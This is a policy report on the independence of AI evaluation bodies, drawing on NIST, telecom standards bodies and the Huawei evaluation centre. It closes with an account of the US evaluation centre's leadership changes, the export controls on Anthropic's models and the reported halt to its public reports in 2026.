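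A formal agreement between NIST and the NSA may also have discouraged dissent. Under the 1989 version, a joint group reviewed new security techniques before publication. If the agencies could not agree within 60 days, either could refer the matter to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce, and NIST could not act until the dispute was resolved. Felten thought it would have been improper to read this as giving the NSA a veto. The 2010 version kept the joint review but dropped the procedure for disputes.

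The Visiting Committee recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, keep better public records and hold open competitions where possible. It also said NIST must be able to reject the NSA's advice. NIST told the reviewers that it would now name the NSA in any standard the agency contributed to. Felten understood that NIST had also acquired an expert on elliptic curves. NIST (2015) replied formally to the recommendations that February. A few months later it issued a revised standard without Dual_EC_DRBG, but it still had a duty to consult the NSA.

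Cutting off the NSA completely would have meant losing useful advice. In the 1970s, the agency's advice strengthened the inner workings of an earlier standard, the Data Encryption Standard, against a form of attack that academic researchers discovered only later. But the agency also weakened the standard by arguing for shortening the key from 64 bits to 56, which reduced the number of possible keys by a factor of 256. Felten knew of no technical reason for the shorter key.

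AI evaluation bodies depend on intelligence agencies in a similar way, since these agencies know more about cyberattacks and weapons than almost anyone else. An agency that could exploit a flaw in a foreign AI model might not want an evaluator to publish it, and outsiders would struggle to notice the omission. Even with Dual_EC_DRBG, which cryptographers had publicly warned about long before, NIST stopped recommending the algorithm only after a leak, seven years after publishing it.

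### Face recognition tests

NIST's tests of face recognition software are a more encouraging example. Developers submit their algorithms voluntarily. NIST runs the software itself on photographs they have not seen, so developers cannot train a program to recognise the test images. It then publishes each developer's error rates by name. In 2023 NIST split the programme, then called the Face Recognition Vendor Test, into one part for identifying people and one for analysing images.

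According to NIST, a developer may submit one algorithm every four months for most of the tests. This limits the advantage of submitting many versions until one does well by luck. If several versions are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the best of three will on average score about 0.8 standard deviations above their true level, and the best of a hundred about 2.5. Large sets of photographs further reduce the role of chance.

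In December 2019 the programme published findings that must have been unwelcome to many of its participants. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) measured how the accuracy of nearly 200 algorithms varied between groups of people (NIST, *Face Technology Evaluations*). Error rates differed by sex, age, and race or country of birth (Defense Daily, *NIST Study Finds Demographics Make a Difference in Face Recognition Algorithms*). Many algorithms falsely matched two different people 10 to 100 times as often in some groups as in others. Such an error could let a stranger unlock someone's phone or lead the police to the wrong person.

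NIST continued this work after the initial study. It published another report on demographic differences in 2022, and NIST's *FRTE Demographics* has a table of error rates by age, sex and race with updates as late as March 2025. NIST has also kept publishing accuracy rankings. In January 2026, an algorithm from Entrust ranked 178th in one category, up from 289th for its predecessor, according to Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE*. NIST published another edition of the rankings in March, and in August the French company Idemia was advertising first places in newly published results (SecurityWorldMarket's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* (2026)).

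The programme is good evidence that a department with a promotional mandate can host rigorous tests and publish findings that embarrass companies. It is weaker evidence about how well such a programme resists pressure, because none of these accounts describes a minister or company trying to suppress a result, as Weeks did in 1953.

The market also makes NIST's task easier than an AI institute's. NIST ranks hundreds of algorithms, so the programme can survive losing any one developer. A good result helps developers sell their software to governments, which gives them a reason to take part even if they might do badly. But the leading AI developers can find customers without an institute's approval. NIST can also check whether two photographs show the same person, which gives it the kind of agreed standard that AI evaluation often lacks.

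In voluntary tests, developers decide which algorithm to submit, and it may differ from the one their customers use. An AI institute that examines a model before release has the same problem if the developer later changes the model or its safeguards.

### NPL under a private operator

Britain has changed who runs its measurement institute twice in recent decades. In 1995 the government hired the services company Serco to operate the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), but kept ownership. NPL's main task was still to maintain the national measurement standards, and the state continued to pay for most of that work. At the start of 2015 the government took over the operating company from Serco, with the universities of Strathclyde and Surrey as partners. The government said it wanted closer ties with academic research, and it did not accuse Serco of distorting measurements.

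The best-known official criticism from this period came in 2006, when the National Audit Office examined a private finance contract for new laboratories at NPL. The government and the contractor, a joint venture of Serco and the builder John Laing, had agreed to end it in 2004. The contractor had struggled to meet the strict requirements for conditions such as temperature, without which precise measurements are impossible. The contract therefore threatened the rigour of NPL's work, even though nobody had tried to influence a result.

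NPL's history is only modest evidence that a private operator makes little difference to impartiality. Work on national measurement standards rarely leads to findings that harm a particular company, so a biased operator would have had few chances to show its bias. Foreign institutes would also have noticed if British measurements had drifted from their own. A private operator of an AI evaluation body would face much stronger temptations, particularly if it also sold services to AI developers.

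### Accreditation rules for a laboratory inside a larger body

Many testing laboratories belong to organisations with other interests, such as manufacturers or ministries. The international standard ISO/IEC 17025 sets requirements for testing and calibration laboratories, including how they manage these interests. An accreditation body sends assessors to check that a laboratory meets the requirements.

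The current edition, from 2017, makes a laboratory responsible for its own impartiality but does not require it to be a separate organisation. The laboratory must not let commercial, financial or other pressures compromise its work. It must keep looking for risks to its impartiality, including those from its owners, management, funding and staff, and be able to show how it removes or reduces any it finds. An AI institute in a ministry that courts technology companies would have to list that relationship as a risk. It might respond with a written rule that only the head of testing can approve or change a result.

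ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, is more specific about separation. Its 2012 edition divides inspection bodies into three types according to their links with the items they inspect. AI institutes do not need accreditation under this standard, but the types are useful for comparing possible hosts.

| Type | Position of the inspection body | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| A | Independent of those who design, make, supply, buy, own, use or maintain the items | An institute whose host neither builds nor uses the models it tests |
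| B | A separate part of an organisation that is involved with the items, inspecting only for that organisation | A developer's internal test team |
| C | Part of an organisation that is involved with the items, but also able to inspect for others | An institute in a research agency that builds its own models and tests those of other developers |

On a strict reading, many government institutes would not qualify as Type A, because their host departments buy and use the AI models the institutes test. A ministry that has given a chatbot to thousands of officials has its own reasons to hope the evaluator finds nothing wrong with it. Critics of industry influence often overlook this conflict of interest.

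The types are less useful for identifying a promotional mandate. A ministry that wants AI companies to invest, but neither builds nor uses their models, could avoid every activity that the standard rules out for Type A. The evaluator would still have to satisfy the general rules on impartiality, but these leave much to the assessors' judgement.

Neither standard would have helped Astin much. He already had competent staff and a blinded test. Weeks removed him as director and blocked the publications, but never made the Bureau change a measurement. ISO/IEC 17025 doesn't give the head of a laboratory a fixed term or require the laboratory to publish, and it requires laboratories to keep most of what they learn about a client confidential. An accredited AI institute could therefore measure a model's dangers impartially and never publish the results.

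## Telecom standards bodies and equipment testing

A "standard" can be a reference quantity that a national metrology institute maintains, or a written specification that lets one company's phone work on another's network. Most telecom specifications come from standards bodies, whose members, mostly companies, agree on the text. These bodies have no ministry above them, so their record shows what happens when the industry supplies both the experts and the votes. For equipment testing, the best telecom example is a British centre that examined Huawei's equipment at Huawei's expense.

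### How ETSI and 3GPP make decisions

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) and similar bodies in countries such as Japan and South Korea write mobile phone standards together through the Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP). *Unpacking 3GPP Standards* (2015) describes 3GPP as a consortium of seven standards organisations.

Member companies send 3GPP technical proposals for reaching an agreed goal, such as faster data transmission. Engineers debate the proposals in specialist groups until they reach a consensus. One of them, acting as editor, then turns the winning ideas into a draft, which the group revises over a series of meetings (RCR Wireless). Consensus usually requires more than a simple majority but less than unanimity. The companies choose which engineers to send and pay for their time, so a large company can follow more of the work than a small one. ETSI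 has also given some members more votes than others. In 1998, its voting weights reflected companies' revenues in the mobile market, according to *Patents in Standards and Innovation*, a University of Tokyo doctoral thesis (Kang, 2014).

The scientists who tested the AD-X2 battery additive worked for the US government and gained nothing if it failed, whereas an engineer in 3GPP works for a company that may earn licence fees for years if its proposal wins. But company engineers know the technology very well, and rivals have good reason to look for faults in each other's proposals. If a government let a similar committee specify AI safety tests, the tests would probably be well informed, but developers would help decide what counted as a pass.

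### Commercial stakes and delay in internet standards

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, changed from a mostly academic group into a commercial one during the 1990s. People from private companies made up about half of its participants in 1993 and over 80 per cent by 2001. In *Standard Setting Committees* (a 2010 manuscript that became a journal article in 2012), Simcoe used 2,601 drafts that committees considered between 1993 and 2003 to measure how this change affected the time they took to agree.

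Commercial committees might be slow simply because they handle harder technical problems. To allow for this, Simcoe used a second kind of document, which goes through the same review, often in the same committee, but does not receive the organisation's endorsement. Companies have little reason to fight over these documents. In simplified form, he estimated

days to agreement = *a* + *bC* + *cS* + *τCS* + error,

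where *C* is the percentage of addresses on the committee's mailing list that belonged to commercial organisations, and *S* is 1 for a standard and 0 for a document without endorsement. The term *b* captures anything that slows all of a commercial committee's documents, such as technical complexity. The term *τ* is the extra delay for standards, where companies have something to win or lose.

Simcoe's main estimate of *τ*, the extra delay for each percentage-point increase in the commercial share, was 7.8 days. Since that share grew by about 30 percentage points in the 1990s, this implies an extra delay of 234 days, or about eight months, for a typical standard. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because the estimate varied with the method. It fell to 5.4 days when he compared documents only within the same committee, and rose to 12.3 when he allowed for authors switching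 a controversial draft from one kind of document to the other. For standards alone, it was 4.2 days, or about four months in total.

The delays were longest in areas such as internet applications, where technology was changing fastest. Standards with academic or non-profit authors also took three to six months longer than others, relative to documents without endorsement. Simcoe suggested that these authors had less to bargain with, because they usually worked on only one or two standards and could not trade support across several. Non-commercial contributors included research institutes such as South Korea's ETRI, which now houses the country's AI institute.

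In Simcoe's model of a committee, some delay is worthwhile because each member's proposal improves with time. The committee waits too long only if members gain privately from winning and winners cannot compensate losers efficiently. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a losing company would accept a rival's design in return for a concession worth 10 to it, but half the value of any concession is lost, for example because a compromise makes the design clumsier. The winner must then give up 20. If settling now is worth only 15 to the winner, the companies keep arguing, even though a settlement would leave them better off overall.

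The study measured delay rather than bias or quality, so it cannot show whether commercial committees produced worse standards. New AI models arrive every few months, so a delay of four to eight months could by itself make an AI evaluation test obsolete.

### Company influence inside 3GPP

Companies also influence standards outside the formal meetings. *Competing Through Cooperation* (Leiponen, 2008) followed 3GPP members over time and found that firms active in outside industry consortia contributed more to new specifications. Once a firm became central to 3GPP's committees, it could also influence unfinished specifications by requesting changes. Firms that join many consortia may also have more engineers or better ideas, so consortium membership may not explain all of the difference. But the study suggests that voting rules cover only part of a company's influence.

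Kang and Bekkers (2015), in *Just-in-time patents and the development of standards*, examined a more direct way for a company to profit. A standard-essential patent covers technology that every product following the standard must use, so every manufacturer needs a licence from the patent's owner. The owner benefits whether or not the technology improves the standard. An earlier version of the study, in Kang's thesis, covers 77 meetings held between 1999 and 2010 by the 3GPP group responsible for the radio link between phones and base stations.

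In the seven days before meetings, companies applied for 6.8 patents a week that they later declared essential to a standard, compared with 4.0 a week during meetings and 2.6 a week at other times. The increase before meetings came mostly from inventors who were about to attend. Firms that sent nobody did not file more before meetings, but their applications doubled during them, from 0.4 to 0.8 a week. Kang thought these firms were reading other companies' proposals online and patenting combinations of them.

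Kang also checked which of about 14,500 US patents and applications by people who had attended at least one meeting were later declared essential by their owners. His estimates imply that patents filed in the week before a meeting had about a 10 per cent chance of being declared essential, compared with about 6 per cent for those filed between meetings. Patents filed during a meeting had no significant advantage, perhaps because it was too late to bargain for them.

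Some of this has an innocent explanation, since a company about to show an invention to its rivals has good reason to apply for a patent first. But essential patents that participants filed just before meetings received fewer citations from later patents than their other essential patents, which suggests that the inventions were less important. The former director of one company's research laboratory described sending staff to a meeting and having them combine other participants' ideas into patent applications in their hotel room that night. The main weakness of the evidence is that owners declare their own patents essential, and nobody checked these declarations for the study.

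The practice was more common among firms that had dominated the previous generation of mobile technology, which Kang identified by their ETSI voting weights. The companies with the most influence over a standard were therefore among the most likely to use its meetings this way. AI developers on a committee that specified safety tests would have a similar opportunity, although they would gain from tests that suited their own models rather than from patents.

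### The secret weakness in TETRA radio encryption

TETRA is an ETSI standard for the radios that police forces, railways and power companies use in more than 120 countries. ETSI published most of the standard in the 1990s but kept the encryption algorithms secret. Only radio manufacturers and others who signed a confidentiality agreement could see them.

Three researchers at the Dutch company Midnight Blue extracted the algorithms from a Motorola radio. Manufacturers advertised one of them, TEA1, as having an 80-bit key, but the researchers found a hidden step that reduced the key to 32 bits. This cut the number of keys an attacker would have to try by a factor of about 280 trillion, and the researchers could find the right one in less than a minute on an ordinary laptop. They also found a separate flaw in the published part of the standard that affected radios using any of the algorithms.

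Midnight Blue reported the TETRA vulnerabilities to the Dutch cyber security agency in December 2021, and the public learned of them on 24 July 2023, according to Critical Comms' *Five TETRA vulnerabilities found, as full findings released*. The researchers called the shortened key a backdoor. ETSI (2023) rejected the word the same day, saying that it had specified TETRA's security with national security agencies and that export controls determined the strength of the encryption. Wouter Bokslag of Midnight Blue answered that deliberately weakening encryption without telling the public fitted the definition of a backdoor (Dark Reading).

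Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs ETSI's TETRA committee, said in Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"* that a group of ETSI cryptographers, some of whom worked for governments, had designed the algorithms. The committee did not know about the shortened key until the group delivered the finished software. Murgatroyd said that a full-strength key would have made the radios impossible to export. An ETSI spokeswoman added that manufacturers had known about the reduction and could have advised their customers.

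Export law would have limited the key's strength no matter who wrote the standard, so the weak key is poor evidence about ETSI's independence, and ETSI's secrecy is better evidence. When asked why ETSI had not at least told users the key's true strength, Murgatroyd said the algorithms were private. ETSI had also kept its three replacement algorithms secret, on what he called the "strong recommendations of governments". He agreed that ETSI could publish them without government permission, but said he did not know why it didn't.

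ETSI reversed this policy within months. At an October 2023 meeting that included manufacturers, users and governments, the committee agreed by full consensus to publish the algorithms, as ETSI (2023) announced in November. Zero Day's *European Standards Body Votes to Release Secret Algorithms* reported that the decision covered all seven algorithms, including the replacements.

As with Dual_EC_DRBG at NIST, the experts who designed or advised on the encryption included officials who might have benefited from weak encryption. ETSI's position outside government did not prevent this. Both bodies changed course only after outsiders made the problem public. An AI evaluation body that keeps its methods secret would lose the protection of outside scrutiny. It could instead publish each test's method and limits and keep only the exact questions private, much as NIST does with its face recognition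 photographs.

### The EU's 2022 change to voting on standards

The European Commission can ask European standards bodies to write standards that support EU law. *Regulation (EU) 2022/2480 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), adopted in December 2022, now allows only national standards bodies from the European Economic Area to make certain decisions about these standards. The rule has applied since July 2023, according to CEN-CENELEC (2023), the two European standards organisations that work alongside ETSI.

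The Commission proposed the law because, according to its preamble, standards bodies that carry out such requests should take account of the EU's interests, policy objectives and values, and of the wider public interest. The preamble also calls for balanced representation of small firms, consumers, and environmental and social groups (EU Monitor). National governments presented the change as a way to protect European values and fundamental rights in digital technology (IEU Monitoring). Agence Europe (2022) reported that the change also stopped non-EU national standards bodies from hindering this work.

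The change matters most for ETSI, where companies have votes. It reduces their power over the final decision but does not provide independent engineers to write the drafts. If Leiponen and Kang are right that companies gain much of their influence through alliances and early proposals, companies will keep much of that influence. National bodies may also favour their own countries' industries. The law therefore makes requested standards more accountable to Europe, but it may not make them more independent of business.

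### The Huawei evaluation centre

Under a 2010 agreement with the British government, the Chinese telecoms company Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, that November to check its equipment in Britain's phone networks. Huawei owned the building, employed the staff and paid all the costs. Under the accreditation rules for inspection bodies, the centre would at best have counted as Type C, the least independent type.

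The government controlled much of the rest. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, sponsored the centre's staff for security clearance at the level required of intelligence officers. Staff who failed the vetting had to leave. The centre's managing director until 2015 had spent 40 years at GCHQ. GCHQ and Huawei agreed on a shortlist of candidates to succeed him. Two GCHQ officials and one Huawei executive interviewed them, and Huawei approved the appointment.

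In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee called for a stronger role for GCHQ and an urgent review of the centre's effectiveness. The government's National Security Adviser carried out the review and judged the centre sufficiently independent, but recommended a board to oversee it. The adviser also concluded that keeping the centre inside Huawei was the best way to guarantee complete access to the company's products, code and engineers.

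The oversight board began work in 2014. Its chair was Ciaran Martin, GCHQ's head of cyber security, who later led the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), GCHQ's public-facing cyber agency. A Huawei executive was deputy chair, and other members came from government departments and phone companies. The board aimed for consensus, but GCHQ had the final say in any disagreement. It published its annual reports to the National Security Adviser.

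The board also hired the accountants Ernst & Young to audit whether the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters. The results below come from the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 1st Annual Report* (2015) and its 2017 and 2018 reports, except those for 2019 and 2020, which come from the law firm Skadden (2019) and Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*. A dash means these sources do not give the result.

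| Report | Board's main conclusion | Audit of independence from Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Risks to national security sufficiently mitigated | No major concerns; three low-rated weaknesses |
| 2017 | Risks sufficiently mitigated | — |
| 2018 | Only limited assurance that risks were sufficiently mitigated | No major concerns; two low-rated findings |
| 2019 | "Serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security competence | — |
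| 2020 | Only limited assurance about long-term risks | No major concern |

The board, including its Huawei executives, reached its 2018 conclusion unanimously. The 2019 report did not attribute the defects to Chinese state interference. In 2020 the board described a flaw of "national significance" in equipment already in use, and said it had seen nothing to give it confidence that Huawei could complete its planned improvements (Converge Digest). A later report noted considerable progress by Huawei in some areas but found "no overall improvement" in its software engineering and security over three years (Total Telecom).

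The change in 2018 came from a basic problem with the tests. The centre examined source code, which a computer converts into the program that runs on the equipment. It therefore needed to show that the code it examined had produced the program in Britain's networks. The obvious check was to convert the code again and compare the results, but Huawei's process did not produce the same program each time. By the 2018 report, engineers had solved this for one of four trial products.

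Huawei's headquarters had also been sending the centre only part of the source code. By December 2017 the company had resent every package, and each contained more code than before. Being inside the company had therefore not given the evaluators the complete access that the 2013 review expected.

### The case against the centre

The audits found some of the problems critics would expect in a centre owned by the company it evaluated. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board, Huawei's British management had been setting the centre's staff bonuses by company criteria, and the centre's managers learned the amounts only after Huawei issued them. The board rated this a low risk and had the centre's managers review future bonuses. But Huawei still controlled the money, much as Gujarat's factories had controlled their auditors' pay.

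The audits also examined only whether Huawei's headquarters could interfere with the centre, not whether the board was independent of the government. GCHQ had helped design the arrangement, judged the quality of the centre's work and chaired the board that reported on whether it was succeeding. Like the NSA, GCHQ might also have had reasons to keep some flaws secret, though these reports contain no evidence that it did.

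The early reports were probably too reassuring. The 2017 report described the missing code and the failure to reproduce programs but still concluded that the risks were sufficiently mitigated. A year later, the board said the same problems limited the assurance it could give. The delay may reflect caution about accusing Huawei before its engineers had found the cause. It may also reflect the government's reluctance to admit its arrangement was not working.

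### Why a centre inside Huawei produced adverse findings

Huawei formally had all the powers of a host institution, yet the oversight board published harsher conclusions about Huawei than most AI evaluation bodies have published about any developer. The most likely explanation is that Huawei did not control the decisions that mattered most for independence. The NCSC's technical directors approved the list of products to test, GCHQ vetted the staff, and the board decided what to publish. In terms of Laffont and Tirole's model, Huawei could penalize its employees for an adverse finding but could not easily keep that finding from the government.

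Huawei also had strong reasons to cooperate. It sold equipment to nearly all of Britain's large phone companies, and the arrangement existed to reassure a government worried about those sales. Closing the centre or refusing to hand over code would probably have hurt its business more than a critical report would. This may also explain why its executives accepted the 2018 conclusion, and GCHQ could have overruled them anyway.

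It also helped that the defects could be checked. Huawei's own engineers could test whether compiling the same source code twice produced the same program, and they confirmed the problem. A judgement about whether Huawei could be trusted would have been easier to dispute.

A less flattering explanation is that Huawei was a politically easy target. It was a foreign company that US officials had long criticised, and Britain had no national champion to protect. The board's reports therefore do not show that the same arrangement would produce equally frank findings about a domestic company, or one whose investment ministers wanted. But the government had allowed Huawei into the networks and assured Parliament that it was managing the risks, so the later reports embarrassed ministers as well as Huawei.

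AI developers could pay for similar centres, where government-vetted staff would examine their models from the inside. Evaluators would get far more access than they do in voluntary tests before release, and companies rather than taxpayers would bear the cost. The government would need enough technical skill to supervise the work and enough power over the market to make refusal expensive, as Britain had with Huawei. A country that needs an AI company's models or investment more than the company needs that country's customers would have much less power to insist on access or publish what it found.

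## The US centre inside a standards agency

The US government has the kind of power over American AI developers that Britain had over Huawei, and in June 2026 it used that power to make Anthropic withdraw two models. The US centre, the government's evaluation body, had little influence on the decision. Officials have publicly confirmed the centre's changes of name and leadership, but most accounts of who gave the centre orders, and why, come from unnamed sources.

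### A mandate to test and to promote

The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at President Biden's direction, and placed it in NIST. In early 2025, under President Trump, the institute narrowly escaped large staff cuts. That May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a planned new name that kept the word "safety". On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", according to MeriTalk, and said the centre would evaluate and "enhance" American innovation. NIST (2025) confirmed that the centre would stay inside the agency.

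The centre's own official mission now combines testing with promotion, whatever its host's mandate may be. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. It also represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" and works for US dominance of international standards. These duties can conflict, because a public finding that an American model is dangerous would give foreign governments a reason to regulate it.

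We can learn less about the centre from its second renaming. In September 2026, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). The centre had its present name by 12 October.

Another part of the Commerce Department promotes AI exports. The International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) describes a new office that will be the "primary national gateway" for selling American AI technology abroad. The office is separate from NIST, and there is no evidence that its staff have tried to influence a test. But Lutnick is responsible for both the office and NIST, much as the Interior Secretary remained responsible for drilling revenue and rig safety after the Minerals Management Service was split.

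### Money

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the centre in the 2026 financial year. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in Transformer, put its actual funding at about $15 million by including a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. On that basis, the article estimated that the British institute had almost six times as much money. ABC News counted only the appropriation and put the ratio at about eight.

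The centre's small budget may affect what it finds. Transformer noted that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American one. Lack of money could explain this, but the centre may instead have done different tests or reported its findings privately.

OpenAI publicly called for a stronger centre at the start of June 2026, which makes it less likely that leading developers were behind the centre's shortage of funds. The request may still have been self-interested because, by Stigler's reasoning, an established developer might prefer a friendly voluntary tester to a regulator.

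### Three heads in three months

In April 2026 the centre got a new director, Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic. The Washington Post, quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), reported that he started on a Monday and the White House forced him out that Thursday. Its anonymous sources said officials objected to his time at Anthropic. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, had declared it a "supply chain risk".

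A Commerce Department official gave a much shorter account, thanking Burns and saying the department had decided to "move in a different direction", according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026).

If the anonymous sources are right, the White House was probably more concerned about its quarrel with Anthropic than about conflicts of interest in general. A government could reasonably worry about a director who had to judge his former employer's products, but Burns had also worked at OpenAI, and none of these accounts mentions an objection to that.

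His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. The Commerce Department announced in April that he would be "the next Director". After he resigned in July, a department official indicated that the appointment had been interim from the start, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). Mitchell (2026) reported in *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* that the department confirmed his departure on 20 July and made NIST's director, Arvind Raman, acting head of the centre. Officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but had not done so by early November.

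The centre kept some expertise at first, despite the turnover among its leaders. In July, Paul Christiano, who had led work on model alignment at OpenAI, was still its head of AI safety, and two sources told Transformer that its testing and research continued.

### Export controls on Anthropic

Unlike the centre, the Commerce Department has powers that can take a model off the market, and it used them on 12 June 2026. Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos or Fable, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company withdrew both models.

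The warning that led to this reportedly came from Amazon. Its chief executive alerted officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and meetings at the White House followed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access*. A security specialist who had read the report shared by Anthropic said Amazon's researchers had obtained output that could help find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic disagreed with the administration. An unnamed senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

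The centre does not seem to have shaped these events. Transformer reported that the centre's staff had apparently tested the model days before the order and that Fall had been briefed on the model's capabilities, but that the test results had little influence. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told Congress that no other agencies had conducted a review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

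Lutnick relaxed the controls in late June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he first allowed Mythos to go to approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees. He then withdrew the controls entirely. His statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, relied on the export bureau's evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands.

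Anthropic said the centre's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". NIST's news list for the centre contains no report of those tests. The public therefore learned the government evaluator's opinion from the company it had evaluated, and could not check whether the company had summarised it fairly.

The Commerce Department stopped Anthropic, an American company, from selling its best products, which counts against the prediction that a department with a promotional mandate will always protect domestic developers. But the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, so the controls are weak evidence of how the department would treat a company it favoured.

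The controls change what is at stake in a voluntary test run by an evaluator in the same department. Developers now have more reason to cooperate, since good relations with the centre might help them avoid or lift a ban. They also have more reason to hide a flaw, because the value of a concealed finding, in Laffont and Tirole's terms, has risen. The evaluator could also come under new pressure from its host, since a Secretary who has restricted a model, or who wants to lift a restriction, would welcome a test that supports that decision. None of the published accounts suggests that anyone pressed the centre's staff to change a result, but the person who decided on the controls also ran the department that chooses the centre's director.

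### The halt in publication

On 9 June 2026, three days before the letter to Anthropic, the Wall Street Journal cited unnamed sources in reporting that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, named one of the officials as Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who works in the White House. The pause was to last while the administration carried out an executive order Trump had signed on 2 June. In her published reply, a White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the pause, and said only that many agencies were contributing to the President's AI plans.

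The reported reason was national security. Officials feared that people could use models such as Mythos to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and that a detailed report on a model's abilities might help them. The executive order also moved some of the work elsewhere. It asked developers to offer new models to the government up to 30 days before a wider release, and told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing.

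A security rationale can justify withholding a method of attack, but it is a weaker reason for withholding every result.

At least one senator asked about the missing reports before August, when ABC News said Congress had raised questions. Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote in a letter on 26 June that the centre's research should be published "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's involvement but argued that public findings help other researchers. He addressed the letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and only copied it to Lutnick, whose department employs the centre's staff.

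ABC News reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but this is too broad. After the reported order, the centre published at least three assessments of Chinese models:

- CAISI (2026) released its findings on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 17 July;
- UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed on 23 July and was updated in August;
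- an assessment of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in mid-August, also appears in the centre's news list on the website of NIST.

The same list includes new guidance on handling incidents and a draft on measuring how much AI helps its users, open for public comment until February 2027.

A separate public assessment of an American model is missing, but this gap is older than the reported order. From the centre's renaming in June 2025 until June 2026, its known published evaluations of named models also covered only Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. It is therefore unclear how much public reporting on American models the order stopped.

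This pattern fits the prediction that an evaluator in the Commerce Department would publish adverse findings about foreign products more readily than about domestic ones. It could also arise without bias, from differences in access. These Chinese developers release their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, so an evaluator can download and test the models without the developers' cooperation. American developers usually keep their weights private and can make confidentiality a condition of access.

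The reports on Chinese models use American models as a standard of comparison. In the test of Kimi K3, the most capable American models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, against 17 for the Chinese model. The report used the American scores to show that the Chinese model was behind, though they could also be read as a warning about American models.

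### Control from the White House

In October 2026 the website The Information, citing a senior Commerce Department official, reported that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross about six months earlier to manage the centre jointly with him, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). If this is accurate, the head of the centre's host department offered to share control of it, so the White House did not have to seize it. The invitation would date from around the time of Burns's removal.

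The Information also reported a plan to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had made this necessary. Neither the White House nor the department immediately responded to Reuters. The centre had about 30 staff in 2024, so losing three senior people could affect much of its work.

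On 8 November, ABC News reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Informal control is harder to oversee than a legal transfer. If a White House official delays a report, Congress may question a Commerce Secretary who did not make the decision, and there may be no written order for an inspector or a court to examine.

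### Lost independence or added influence

Critics told ABC News that White House control could politicise the centre's decisions, and that officials might alter or soften its findings to please the technology industry. The removal of Burns and the halt in publication support the first concern, if the anonymous accounts are right. The evidence for the second is weaker, because no source describes an altered finding or a company asking for the reports to stop. The case therefore does not yet meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for regulatory capture.

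Others argued that being closer to the President could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This is reasonable, because the centre had little influence to lose. It tested Anthropic's technology before the export controls and was apparently ignored. According to Transformer, the controls resulted from a struggle between people who had influence with the President, and nobody at the centre was among them. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) also described a clash between Cairncross and Bessent in June. An evaluator that reports to the White House might at least get its evidence into such arguments, and might gain access to classified information it lacked in a standards agency.

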